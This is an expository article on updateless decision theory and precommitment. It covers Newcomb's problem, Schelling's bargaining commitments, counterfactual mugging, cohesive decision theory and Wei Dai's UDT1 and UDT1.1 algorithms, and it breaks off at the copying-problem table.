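# Updateless decision theory and the value of precommitment in repeated multi-agent games

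## Choosing a policy and choosing an act

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice. In most such theories, an agent learns what it can about its situation and then takes the act that looks best. An updateless agent instead follows the plan that looked best before the information came in, even when the information makes another act look better. Wei Dai proposed the theory in August 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. By then, economists and philosophers had spent half a century studying a closely related idea, usually called commitment, in which a person who cannot or will not reconsider sometimes gets better treatment from others than a person who stays flexible. The value of that advantage, especially when the same players meet repeatedly, can largely be calculated. People still disagree about the harder question of whether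 it can justify an act that plainly does the agent no good by the time it acts.

### Before and after the observation

An act is what an agent does at one decision point. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to everything the agent might observe. For example, taking the umbrella this morning is an act, and "take the umbrella if the forecast is for rain, otherwise leave it" is a policy. The agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before making those observations. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5.

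Let w stand for a way the world might be and P(w) for its prior probability. The updateless agent compares whole policies:

EU(π) = Σ P(w) · U(w, π)

Here π is a policy and U(w, π) is the utility of following it in world w. A case-by-case agent waits for its observation o, replaces P(w) with the updated probability P(w | o), and compares acts:

EU(a | o) = Σ P(w | o) · U(w, a)

Choosing a policy and choosing an act usually lead to the same behaviour. If what happens after a rainy forecast depends only on what the agent does after a rainy forecast, the sum over worlds splits into separate pieces, one for each observation, and the agent maximises the whole by maximising each piece. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) gives an example in which an urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, a program must state the probability that the next ball is red, and it scores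 better the more probability it gave to the colour that comes out. The rule with the best average score over every possible order of the balls is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 5/10 at first and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. An agent that updated on each draw would state the same numbers.

The sum no longer splits when something in the world responds to the whole policy. The payoff after one observation may then depend on what the agent would have done after a different one, or the policy may affect how likely the agent is to make the observation at all. A rival who foresees the agent's reactions can cause this, as can a sufficiently good predictor. In such cases, the best overall policy may include acts that are bad when the agent performs them.

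### Newcomb's problem

The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem. Robert Nozick's 1969 discussion of it is the earliest entry in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. An agent faces an open box holding $1,000 and a closed box, and may take either the closed box alone or both. A predictor who is right, say, 99% of the time has already forecast the agent's choice, and put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if the forecast was that the agent would take that box alone.

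Under causal decision theory, an agent picks the act with the best expected effects, given that its choice cannot change the past. The million is already in the box or it isn't, and either way taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, so the causal agent takes both. Under evidential decision theory, an agent picks the act with the highest expected utility given that it performs that act, so its choice counts as evidence about anything correlated with it. Taking one box is evidence that the box is full, so its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The expected value of taking both is only 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so the evidential agent takes one.

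If the causal agent could make a binding promise a day earlier, before the predictor has studied it, it would gladly promise to take one box, because the promise would cause the predictor to fill that box. Without the promise, it takes both boxes the next day. LessWrong's entry on UDT calls this dynamic inconsistency, meaning that the agent, given the chance to commit early, strictly prefers a different choice from the one it would make in the moment.

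The evidential agent avoids this problem only when it can't see inside the box. In a version with a transparent box, the predictor puts in the million if it forecasts that the agent, on seeing it, would leave the $1,000. An evidential agent that sees the million gets no further evidence about the box's contents from its own choice, so it takes both. The predictor foresees this and nearly always leaves the box empty. Under UDT, an agent should find the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior and then take the action that policy assigns to what it observes. Here the policy "leave the $1,000 if the million is there, take it if not" has an expected value of $990,010, compared with $11,000 for always taking both, so the updateless agent leaves the $1,000 when it sees the million.

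### Games, and reasoning from the end

Predictors that good are rare, but people often deal with others who watch, guess and remember. Game theory studies choices in which each player's payoff depends on what the others do. A player's strategy in a game is a policy in the sense above. The game that matters most here is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below are utilities, with the row player's listed first.

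| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Against a defector, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. The only one in this game is mutual defection, which gives each player 1, although both would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each 3.

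The players need not move at the same time. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, retold a story of Hume's about two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Each does better if they bring in both harvests together than if each works alone. The farmer with the early crop needs help first, and once he has it, returning the favour would only make him worse off. He has no reputation to protect, since he is selling up after the harvest and retiring to Florida. The late farmer first decides whether to help. If he does, the early farmer can return the help or stay at home. Using the table's payoffs, returning the help gives each farmer 3, while staying at home gives the early farmer 5 and his neighbour 0. If the late farmer doesn't help, both work alone and get 1 each.

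Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction. They start with the last decision, work out what the player will do there, and use the answer to work out the decision before it. Once his crop is in, the early farmer would get 5 by staying at home and 3 by helping, so he would stay at home. The late farmer foresees this. He would get 0 by helping and 1 by not helping, so he doesn't help, and both farmers end with 1.

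Backward induction also rules out some Nash equilibria. LessWrong's entry gives the example of Alice, who announces that she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. If Alice is the sort of person who follows through, Bob does best not to steal, and Alice never has to take revenge. Neither gains by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. If Bob did steal, however, revenge would only leave Alice worse off, and a causal agent in her place would let the matter drop. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if every player's strategy remains a best response from every point the game could reach, including points that play never reaches. Alice's threat doesn't meet this condition, so the equilibrium is ruled out under standard theory.

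UDT drops the test. Suppose, for illustration, that a theft lowers Alice's utility by 2, that taking revenge lowers it by a further 3, and that Bob is certain to steal from her if she is forgiving. Forgiveness then has an expected utility of −2. If Bob steals from a vengeful Alice with probability q, vengefulness has an expected utility of −5q, which is better whenever q is below 0.4. The better policy therefore depends on how much Alice's disposition affects Bob's behaviour. If he would steal regardless, vengefulness doesn't deter him, and her utility falls by 5 instead of 2.

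In a repeated game, the same players play the same game round after round, and each can base her act on what happened in earlier rounds. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. A payoff of 3 in every round forever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ), which is 30 when δ is 0.9; a payoff of 1 in every round is worth 10. Repetition creates many new equilibria. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues state the main result, the folk theorem, in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*: if the players are patient, the equilibrium payoffs of the repeated game include every feasible combination that gives each player at least what she can secure for herself. In the prisoner's dilemma, that includes steady cooperation at 3 each, steady defection at 1 each, and many outcomes in between. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium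 the players reach, so it can matter a great deal that one of them commits first.

### Two ways a commitment can pay

Precommitment means binding oneself in advance to an act or policy that one may later wish to abandon. When one player learns of the other's commitment before choosing, the committed player is the leader, and the player who makes the best response is the follower. The value of commitment is the leader's payoff minus what the same player would get in equilibrium without commitment.

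Suppose the early farmer can commit, in a way his neighbour can see, to returning help if he gets it. The neighbour now expects 3 from helping and 1 from not helping, and so helps. The early farmer gets 3 instead of 1, so the value of commitment is 2. He is the leader even though he acts last, because the leader is the player whose commitment the other learns first. He has to commit to a policy rather than a single act. In a single prisoner's dilemma with simultaneous moves, a leader who commits to cooperating gets 0, because the follower's best response is to defect, and one who commits to defecting gets 1, the same as without commitment.

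The classic account of this kind of advantage is the economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which imagines a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and a seller who knows this. The buyer says he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth, so he would walk away. The seller can see that, and accepts $16,000 if it is better than no sale. The buyer has gained by making one of his own options worse. Schelling called the essence of such tactics "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice".

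He noted that the tactic works only if the seller knows of the bet and understands it. Otherwise the buyer gives up his flexibility for nothing. The bet must also hold. A shrewd seller could find the third party and offer a modest sum for the buyer's release, so the tactic works best when the third party is hard to reach. The bet is also useless if the seller has already bound himself to $19,000, because then there is no sale.

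Threats have the same structure. A person who threatens an act that would hurt both sides does not want to carry it out, before the event or after. He wants to be unable to back down, because the threat works by being believed, and the more certain it is that he would carry it out, the less likely he is to have to. Schelling borrowed a phrase from accident law to describe the general principle, which is that the committed party leaves the other with the "last clear chance" to avoid the damage.

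All these gains come through other people's choices, so the others must observe or predict the policy before they choose. They can observe it through a contract, a public bet or, in an example from Kalai and colleagues, an agent with irreversible instructions. They can predict it from the player's character, past conduct or, if the player is a computer program, its code. Gauthier simply supposed that the neighbour was a good judge of sincerity and the early farmer a poor deceiver.

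The early farmer does better by being reliable only if his neighbour judges him accurately enough. Suppose the neighbour reads his intentions correctly with probability r, and helps only if he judges that the farmer will return the help. A farmer who would return it gets 3 with probability r and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2r. A farmer who would not return it gets 5 if the neighbour misjudges him and 1 otherwise, an average of 5 − 4r. The reliable farmer therefore does better if r is above 2/3. Below that the cheat does better, and at r = 1/2 he averages 3 while the reliable farmer averages 2.

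Commitment can also help an agent coordinate its own choices across different situations, even without an opponent to influence. LessWrong's entry describes a game in which an agent sees the result of a coin flip and then asks for either $10 or $20. It gets that amount only if a simulation shows that it would have made the same request had the coin landed the other way, and otherwise gets nothing. If the agent sees heads and believes it would have asked for $10 on tails, it does best to ask for $10. The same is true if it sees tails and believes it would have asked for $10 on heads, so each request is reasonable given the other. Choosing both requests together, as a single policy, avoids this problem because asking for $20 either way yields more than any other policy.

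### From inconsistent plans to updateless agents

The idea of deciding everything at the start is as old as game theory. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, notes that in 1928 John von Neumann described games as sequences of moves, then reduced them to a single stage at which all players simultaneously choose complete strategies. This reduction leaves open whether a player will want to keep to her strategy once play is under way.

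The economist Robert Strotz took up that question in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), for one person who plans his spending over many years and is free to revise the plan later. Strotz found that he will generally depart from the plan, even if nothing unexpected happens, because of the way people discount the future. Suppose, to adapt LessWrong's example, that a person divides the value of a reward by the number of weeks until it arrives. A year ahead, $200 at 53 weeks is worth about twice as much to him as $100 at 52 weeks (3.8 versus 1.9). When the $100 is half a week away, it is worth 200 to him and the $200, which arrives a week later, is worth only 133, so he takes the $100 instead of waiting as he had planned.

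Strotz proved that a person who is free to revise a plan will consistently follow it only if each further period of delay reduces the weight on a payoff by the same proportion, so that a payoff t periods away has weight k^t for some constant k. Repeated games with a fixed discount factor use this form. When a player in one of these games wants to abandon a plan, the reason must lie in what the other players know and expect, not in the kind of impatience Strotz described.

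Strotz saw two sensible responses for a person who knows he is inconsistent. The person can precommit, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Strotz did this in a small way by taking his salary over twelve months instead of nine and forgoing the interest. The person can instead choose only plans he will actually carry out, which Strotz called consistent planning. Strotz did not think the person should simply obey the old plan, and his reason is an objection that any defender of updateless choice has to answer. He wrote that it is not rational to keep to a plan only because it was once the best if it is no longer the best.

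Schelling's essay followed within a year. In his later recollection, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling wrote that the idea struck him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's book on games (he had not read the book), and that he then saw it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. The essay became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1960. Strotz and Schelling both assumed that a person who wants to be bound generally needs something to bind him, such as a penalty, a contract, or a reputation at stake.

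The philosophers Edward McClennen and David Gauthier denied that a rational person always needs such a device. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains their view, a rational person deliberates in the way that serves their concerns best, and always selecting the best act of the moment does not do this. Gauthier gives the example of a farmer who wants to assure his neighbour sincerely that he will return his help. The farmer cannot sincerely promise what he believes he will have sufficient reason not to do. If his reasons come from the best whole course of action open to him, he can give the assurance, get the help, and return it. He would like even better to give a sincere assurance and then betray his neighbour, but he cannot choose that course as a whole, since choosing to give the assurance already involves intending to keep it.

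Gauthier set out a good reply that his opponent could make. The farmer may benefit from believing that he has reason to return the help, and perhaps he should talk himself into believing it, but the belief is still false, because when the time comes, staying at home serves his aim. On this view, it is rational for the farmer to make himself irrational. Gauthier rejected the reply but conceded that, because people deliberate from changing points in time, no account of reasons can guarantee that acting on them successfully will always make one's life go as well as possible.

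A case published by the philosopher Gregory Kavka in 1983 divides the two camps. A billionaire will pay a person $1 million if, at midnight, that person intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The money will arrive hours before the time for drinking, so by the afternoon the person will have nothing to gain by drinking. A person who knows this will struggle to form the intention the night before. McClennen and Gauthier held that someone who did well to adopt the plan is rationally required to drink. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no general agreement on that, and some philosophers count the conclusion as evidence against McClennen and Gauthier's view.

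Dai began instead by asking, in a post of August 2009, what a computer program should output given its own code and a record of everything it has observed. The procedure he described has no explicit step of updating on the observations. A comment under the post illustrates the idea with a program whose designer had time to write out a table of the best output for every possible input, so that the program only has to return the entry for the input it receives. In February 2010 Dai revised the theory so that the agent compares whole policies directly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later developed a closely related theory, functional decision theory. Timelines Wiki quotes a note that describes Dai's proposal as following Gauthier's paper.

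Dai's agent resembles Gauthier's farmer but goes further. The farmer gave an assurance, and the person in Kavka's story formed an intention, so each has an earlier decision to honor. An updateless agent is supposed to behave as if it had already made every commitment it would have wanted to make, including those it never had occasion to consider. It may therefore have to keep its side of a bargain that it first hears of when its side is due.

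## Counterfactual mugging: paying for a benefit in the branch that did not happen

The standard example of such a bargain comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a perfect predictor with a reputation for complete honesty, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The agent first hears of the game after the toss, when Omega explains these rules, reports that the coin landed tails and asks for the money. Paying will bring the agent no benefit, and the two will never meet again.

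If utility is proportional to money, the two policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The updateless agent therefore pays. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box receives the million. Here, the agent that pays loses $100 and knows that the branch with the $10,000 that justified its policy did not happen.

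Paying can be the better policy even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. Suppose Omega predicts correctly with probability q, both for agents that would pay and for agents that would refuse. The paying policy is then worth ½ × q × $10,000 − ½ × $100, or 5,000q − 50. The refusing policy earns money only when Omega wrongly expects payment, so it is worth 5,000(1 − q). Paying is better when q is above 0.505. This threshold is barely above chance because the reward is a hundred times the payment. With a reward of only $200, q would have to be above 0.75.

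### Dai's first algorithm

Dai used Nesov's problem as the first example in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The algorithm in that post is now called UDT1, and McAllister wrote it out formally in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*.

The agent is a program S that takes everything it has observed as input X and returns an output Y. The world is also a program, but the agent doesn't know which one, so it works with a list of programs that might describe the world. Some of these programs call S as a subroutine. A program's execution history is the full record of what happens when it runs. The agent's utility function U assigns a number to each combination E of execution histories, with one history per program on the list.

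The agent also needs some way to judge how its output would affect those histories. Dai called this its "mathematical intuition". In McAllister's notation it is a function M(X, Y, E), which gives the probability that the programs would produce the histories E if S returned Y on input X. For each possible output, the agent computes

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

and returns the output with the highest total.

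In the mugging, the agent starts with $100, and the world program has two possible runs, one for each side of the coin, each with weight ½. In the tails run, the program gives S the input "tails" and deducts $100 if S outputs "pay". In the heads run, the program never gives S that input. It runs Omega's prediction routine, which computes what S would output given "tails", and adds $10,000 if that output is "pay". (Dai's code reverses the roles of heads and tails.)

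S receives the input "tails" and considers its two possible outputs. If it returns "pay", the tails run ends with $0 and the heads run with $10,100, an average of $5,050. If it returns "refuse", both runs end with $100. So S pays, because paying is better by an average of $4,950, as before. The mathematical intuition, M, links the agent's answer to Omega's forecast. If Omega's routine were unreliable, M would assign a lower probability to a heads run that ends with $10,100, and the average for paying would fall.

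A case-by-case agent would have discarded the heads run once it learned the coin had landed tails. Dai's agent may ignore a program only if the program never gives S the input in question and doesn't depend on S's answer in any other way. The heads run depends on that answer through Omega's routine, so it stays in the sum at its original weight. This holds whether Omega runs a copy of S or any other procedure that always gives the same answer, because the two outputs agree as a matter of logic.

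The algorithm is far from complete. Dai had no general method for assigning probabilities to mathematical facts, and he called using expected utility for that kind of uncertainty a temporary placeholder. He also did not know how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. UDT1 chooses its output for each input separately, which causes trouble in some games and led him to revise it as UDT1.1.

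### When an updateless agent learns

An agent that never updates can still learn from experience, as Dai's urn example shows. The urn holds five red and five white balls, whose colours can come out in 252 equally likely orders. Suppose the first two balls are red. The program's prediction for the third ball affects its score only in the 56 orders that begin with two reds, and the third ball is red in 21 of those. The prediction that maximises the average score over all 252 orders is therefore 21/56, or 3/8, which is what a person would get by updating on the two draws. The calculation still includes the other 196 orders, but this prediction doesn't affect the score in them.

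In the sample run that Dai printed, the program's total score is about −7.98. Each prediction's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. A program that always answered 0.5 would have scored −10.

*On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew, 2023) traces the general result behind this to a 1967 argument by I. J. Good, which Peter M. Brown extended in 1976. Suppose a person knows which decision she will face and expects to receive some evidence first. Judged by her current beliefs, no plan has higher expected utility than updating on the evidence and then choosing the option with the highest expected utility, and for some decisions every other plan has lower expected utility. The result assumes that her choice doesn't affect which state of the world obtains. That assumption fails in counterfactual mugging, because whether Omega gives the agent $10,000 on heads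 depends on what the agent would do on tails.

### Before the toss and after it

Causal and evidential agents both refuse to pay once they know the coin has landed tails. The causal agent would only lose $100 by paying. The evidential agent treats its choice as evidence about what it will receive, but given that the coin landed tails, neither choice is evidence that it will receive $10,000. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* lists the same two verdicts.

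Either agent might have wanted to bind itself to pay before the toss. Nesov described a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it refuses Omega. On tails, refusing would cost $1,000 and paying only $100, so even a case-by-case agent would pay, and Omega would foresee this. The contract is worth up to $4,950 before the toss.

Timing matters for the causal agent. If Omega has already made its prediction, signing the contract can no longer cause a favourable one. Signing would only cost the agent $100 on tails, an average loss of $50, so the causal agent won't sign. The evidential agent still will, provided it hasn't yet learned how the coin landed, because its signature is evidence that Omega predicted payment. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham, 2010) draws a similar contrast in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born,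 a causal agent fully able to bind itself would still take both boxes and end up with $1,000.

This is dynamic inconsistency without the impatience that Strotz studied. The agent values money as it did before and has correctly updated on true information. Philosophers distinguish three ways of handling a plan that one will later want to abandon. A naive chooser adopts whatever plan looks best now without asking whether she will carry it out. A sophisticated chooser works out what she will do at each later point and plans around it, much as Strotz recommended. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and keeps to it.

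Suppose someone offers all three Nesov's contract for $50 before Omega makes its prediction. The naive chooser intends to pay on tails, so she sees no need for the contract. But she would change her mind if the coin landed tails, and Omega foresees this, so she averages nothing. The sophisticated chooser knows that she would refuse to pay, so she buys the contract and averages $4,900. The resolute chooser pays without a contract and averages $4,950. If nobody is selling contracts, the sophisticated chooser does no better than the naive one.

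Resolute choice looks best here, but only for someone who will be resolute. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar and expects to start drinking if she goes. Her best plan, if she could follow it, would be to go and not drink. A sophisticated chooser stays at home, but someone using a rule that ranks plans on the assumption that she will follow them goes to the bar.

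It is also unclear whether a rational agent can be resolute, since she would have to act against her current preferences. Andreou surveys arguments on this question in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*. Some are arguments for not reopening a settled question. In others, the standard of rationality applies to ways of deliberating instead of single acts, so it is rational to follow a beneficial one even when it leads to an act the agent would not otherwise prefer.

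Neither approach quite covers Nesov's agent, which never made a plan that it could keep. Meacham constructed a rule that does. Under what he called cohesive decision theory, an agent does whatever it would have bound itself to do at the start, whether or not it had the chance or even thought of it. It ranks complete strategies by

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) · iu(w)

where CS is a strategy, iu(w) is the initial utility of world w, and ic(w : CS) is the initial probability of w given that the agent follows CS. (Evidential and causal versions of the theory read "given that" differently.) Apart from the notation, this is very close to the updateless agent's comparison of policies. Meacham arrived at it from the philosophical literature, as a counterexample in an argument about whether wanting to be bound is a sign that something is wrong with a theory.

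### Does wanting to be bound show a defect?

The argument goes back to Brian Skyrms, who pointed out in 1982 (quoted in Meacham) that choosing a decision theory for a whole sequence of problems is itself a decision problem. One can therefore use a theory to decide which theory to adopt. A theory is self-recommending if it implies that one should use it, and self-undermining if it implies that one should not.

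Under any decision theory, a person who expects to forget something important or acquire worse values has good reason to want her later self to follow a different rule. Meacham therefore considers only agents who update properly, keep the same values and expect to follow the theory. He finds that even for these agents, both standard theories sometimes imply that following a different rule would be better. For example, an agent who follows evidential theory always takes both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, but can see in advance that always taking one would make it richer.

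His case against causal theory involves Eve and an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. Satan offers her the pieces one by one. The whole apple is worth 1 to Eve, but if she takes infinitely many pieces she loses 10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking the one on offer is always a gain, so as a causal agent she accepts every piece and ends up at −9. She would have done better to follow a rule that stopped after a hundred pieces.

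Defenders of the standard theories can reply that Eve's problem is her inability to commit. Causal theory would recommend that she bind herself to stop if she could, and on this view a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it befalls only agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham calls this the Binding Principle and rejects it, because giving Eve a way to bind herself adds an option and so changes the problem. Doing well in the new problem doesn't improve what the theory recommends in the original one. He accepts a weaker principle, that a result doesn't count against a theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. But cohesive decision theory does avoid Eve's bad result without binding. The bad result in the mugging is also avoidable without binding, since an agent that pays has an expected payoff of $4,950 with no contract.

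Pettigrew goes further and argues that no self-undermining theory can be correct. If a theory is right about which options are rational, then using it must be rational, so a theory that forbids its own use contradicts itself. He shows that the statistician Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory doesn't undermine itself, and *Choosing How to Choose*, a peer-reviewed article, confirms that this version always endorses its own strategies. However, Savage's version assumes that the states of the world don't depend on what the agent chooses, so this result doesn't help an agent who decides case by case when facing Omega.

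A causal theorist can also resist Pettigrew's argument by pointing out that Omega pays people for a predicted disposition. On this view, when someone rewards a disposition to act irrationally, people who follow the correct theory will make less money, but that doesn't affect whether the theory is right about what to do on tails.

Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* (2021) goes further and denies that plans and acts should always agree. One of its examples, from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, is a Newcomb problem followed by a bet. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. The other box is empty. After choosing, the agent bets on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

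Suppose the agent is confident that the predictor expected it to take one box. If it does so and bets that the prediction was right, it makes $125. It would make $175 by taking both boxes and betting that the prediction was wrong. But it knows that it will trust the predictor when it bets. If it took both boxes, it would then gain $100 from the box and lose $75 on the bet, so it takes one box. Ahmed counts it against causal theory that the agent knowingly passes up the better pair of choices. Schwarz answers that the agent controls only its present act at each stage, so it never chooses a pair and should treat its later acts like those of another person. Similarly, neither player in a prisoner's dilemma can bring about mutual cooperation alone.

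An agent that refuses Omega can give the same reply. Once it hears "tails", it can only decide whether to give up $100, and the choice between $4,950 and nothing is no longer open. Its wish to be bound shows that its theory would be bad to adopt before meeting Omega. This is a defect in the theory's advice about the act only if a theory should be judged partly by the effects of holding it, which Meacham and Pettigrew accept in different ways.

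Even by that standard, one bad case may not be enough. Pettigrew points out that a theory can do badly in one situation and make up for it in others. A 2025 University of Oxford lecture handout describes a very cautious agent that turns down bets in a way that lets others exploit it in one series of decisions, but still prefers its own way of choosing because it does well in another. A defender of paying therefore has to say how likely an agent is to meet someone like Omega, and who else it might meet.

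### A mugger who comes back

The case for refusing depends heavily on the meeting happening only once. Suppose instead that Omega returns every round with a new toss and keeps a record. On tails it asks for $100, and on heads it pays $10,000 to anyone who has never refused, so a single refusal forfeits all later payments.

An agent that goes on paying can expect $4,950 from each future round. With discount factor δ, that stream is worth δ × 4,950/(1 − δ) today, since it starts in the next round. When the coin lands tails, a case-by-case agent compares this sum with the $100 it would save by refusing, and it pays if

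100 ≤ δ × 4,950/(1 − δ)

which holds once δ reaches 100/5,050, or about 0.02. If the only reason to discount is that Omega might not come back, a 2% chance of another round after each meeting is enough. The agent is no longer paying for what would have happened on heads. It is buying a good record for the next time the coin does land heads, and a causal agent can approve of that. Above this very low threshold, the updateless agent has no advantage over it.

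The updateless agent regains its advantage if Omega uses predictions as well as the agent's record, and everyone knows which round will be the last. Paying on tails in the last round can't bring any later reward, so a case-by-case agent would refuse. Omega foresees this and pays it nothing on heads. The agent therefore gains nothing by paying in the round before, and by backward induction it refuses from the start. An updateless agent pays on every tails and averages $4,950 a round. If Omega used only the record, the case-by-case agent would refuse only in the last round, because paying in the round before would keep its record clean and so earn it an average of $5,000 in the last.

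Repetition may explain some of the intuitive appeal of paying. According to the LessWrong Wiki's entry on the problem, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an agent that faces the problem repeatedly should pay to improve its chances in the next round, and held that most people say they would pay when Omega is a regular part of their environment.

A commenter on Nesov's post gave an everyday version. A company comes to a woman's house to sell one of the last two tickets in a lottery with a $10,000 prize. She is out, so her friend Bob buys it for her with $100 of his own. It loses, and he asks her to repay him. Most people probably would, but others pointed out that she and Bob are friends and she would like him to do the same again. It is also unclear whether Bob would have kept the prize if she were the kind of person who wouldn't repay him. Intuitions about such cases are weak evidence about the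 case with Omega, because in ordinary life people nearly always deal with each other again.

### The branch that does not exist

Nesov made the coin deterministic so that an agent could not justify paying by supposing that the other outcome is real somewhere. In some interpretations of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a random event occurs in some branch of the universe, so an agent that pays after a random toss might be helping a version of itself in another branch. Nesov's coin lands tails in practically every branch, so no one receives $10,000 in any branch the agent cares about.

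The calculation that favours paying gives each side of the coin a probability of 0.5. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* questions the basis for that number once Omega has announced the result, since the agent now gives tails a probability of 1. The agent made no promise, and it never knew about the deal while it still had a chance of gaining from it.

One commenter replied by imagining that the coin had landed heads. Omega says that it would have handed over $10,000, but it simulated the agent and saw the agent refuse to pay. The agent would then wish that it had been the sort of person who pays, which requires paying when the coin lands tails. Another commenter objected that the coin has already landed, so paying now cannot raise anyone's chance of getting $10,000. Both are right about the facts, but they disagree about whether an agent should choose as though the coin had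 not yet landed.

The success of agents that pay cannot settle this either. If Omega visits a thousand such agents and tosses a separate coin for each, about half receive $10,000, and as a group they end up far richer than a thousand agents that refuse. But one commenter jokingly posed as Omega and asked every reader for $100 based on a single coin toss. In that version, everyone who pays loses $100 and no one receives $10,000. Nesov himself noted, according to LessWrong, that the community's slogan "Rationalists Should Win" could be read as a reason to refuse.

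A symmetric version of the game makes a better case for choosing by policy. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100 and then gives the agent $10,000 if it would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays ends up $9,900 better off. A causal agent reasons that paying now cannot change what it would have done on the other side, so it keeps its $100 either way and receives nothing more. Because the better policy is rewarded in the branch that did happen, the game shows that what an agent would have done in an unreal situation can matter. It doesn't fully answer someone who accepts this but still refuses to pay in Nesov's game, where the reward comes only in the other branch.

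Meacham considers a general form of the complaint, that an agent should act on its current probabilities rather than its initial ones. He replies that this is hard to state without begging the question, because if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility on current probabilities, the complaint assumes the standard theory. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* suggests a compromise, in which the reason to pay lies outside decision theory and is something like cooperation with one's past self. This reason applies better to an agent that once hoped for the deal than to one that had never heard of it.

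Meacham's reply also leaves open which initial probabilities to use. He prefers the ones a person ought to have with no evidence, because the ones she happened to start life with seem arbitrary. A different prior can reverse the verdict. Another commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If an agent's prior gives probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Omega, paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − p) and refusing is worth 10,000p, so an updateless agent should refuse when p is above about 0.33.

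Defenders of paying answered that there is no reason to think No-mega is more likely than an opposite character who rewards people for paying, so the two should roughly cancel. They may well be right, but their answer is only about the agent's prior. An agent that started out expecting No-mega would still have to refuse, even though it is now certain that it has met Omega.

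## Two copies that must act differently

Dai's first algorithm, UDT1, looks for the best output for the one input it has received. In February 2010 Dai published a problem in which this can go wrong. Omega copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and tells each copy its own number. Each then chooses A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if their choices differ, and nothing otherwise.

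Most people would immediately see that copy 1 can take A and copy 2 can take B. Writing a general procedure that finds such answers is difficult.

### One output at a time

Copy 1 runs the program on the input "1" and considers returning A. The payoff also depends on what the same program returns on the input "2", so the agent's mathematical intuition has to link the two outputs somehow. If it assumes that the other copy's output will match, A and B both lead to $0. If it assumes that the other output will be the opposite, A and B both lead to $10, and the agent might break the tie alphabetically by returning A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also returns A, so both copies get nothing, although each expected $10. They would do better if each tossed a fair coin, but their choices would differ only half the time, for an average of $5 each.

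A programmer can make UDT1 return the right outputs by hand-coding an intuition that links success to A on the input "1" and to B on the input "2". When someone proposed this on LessWrong, another participant called it cheating, because the programmer has solved the problem and written the solution into the agent's beliefs. The proposal shows that UDT1 need not fail here, but knowing that the two outputs are logically linked isn't enough to find the answer.

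### Choosing the whole map

Dai's revision, UDT1.1, puts the input aside at first. It considers every map from inputs to outputs that the agent might be following, and each such map is a policy. In McAllister's notation, the mathematical intuition M now takes a whole map f in place of a single input and output. The agent computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

for every f and picks the map f* with the highest total. Only then does it look at its input X, and it returns f*(X). The copying problem has four maps.

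| Map | Output of copy 1 | Output of copy 2 | Each copy receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | A | A | $0 |
| f₂ | B | B | $0 |
| f₃ | A | B | $10 |
| f₄ | B | A | $10 |

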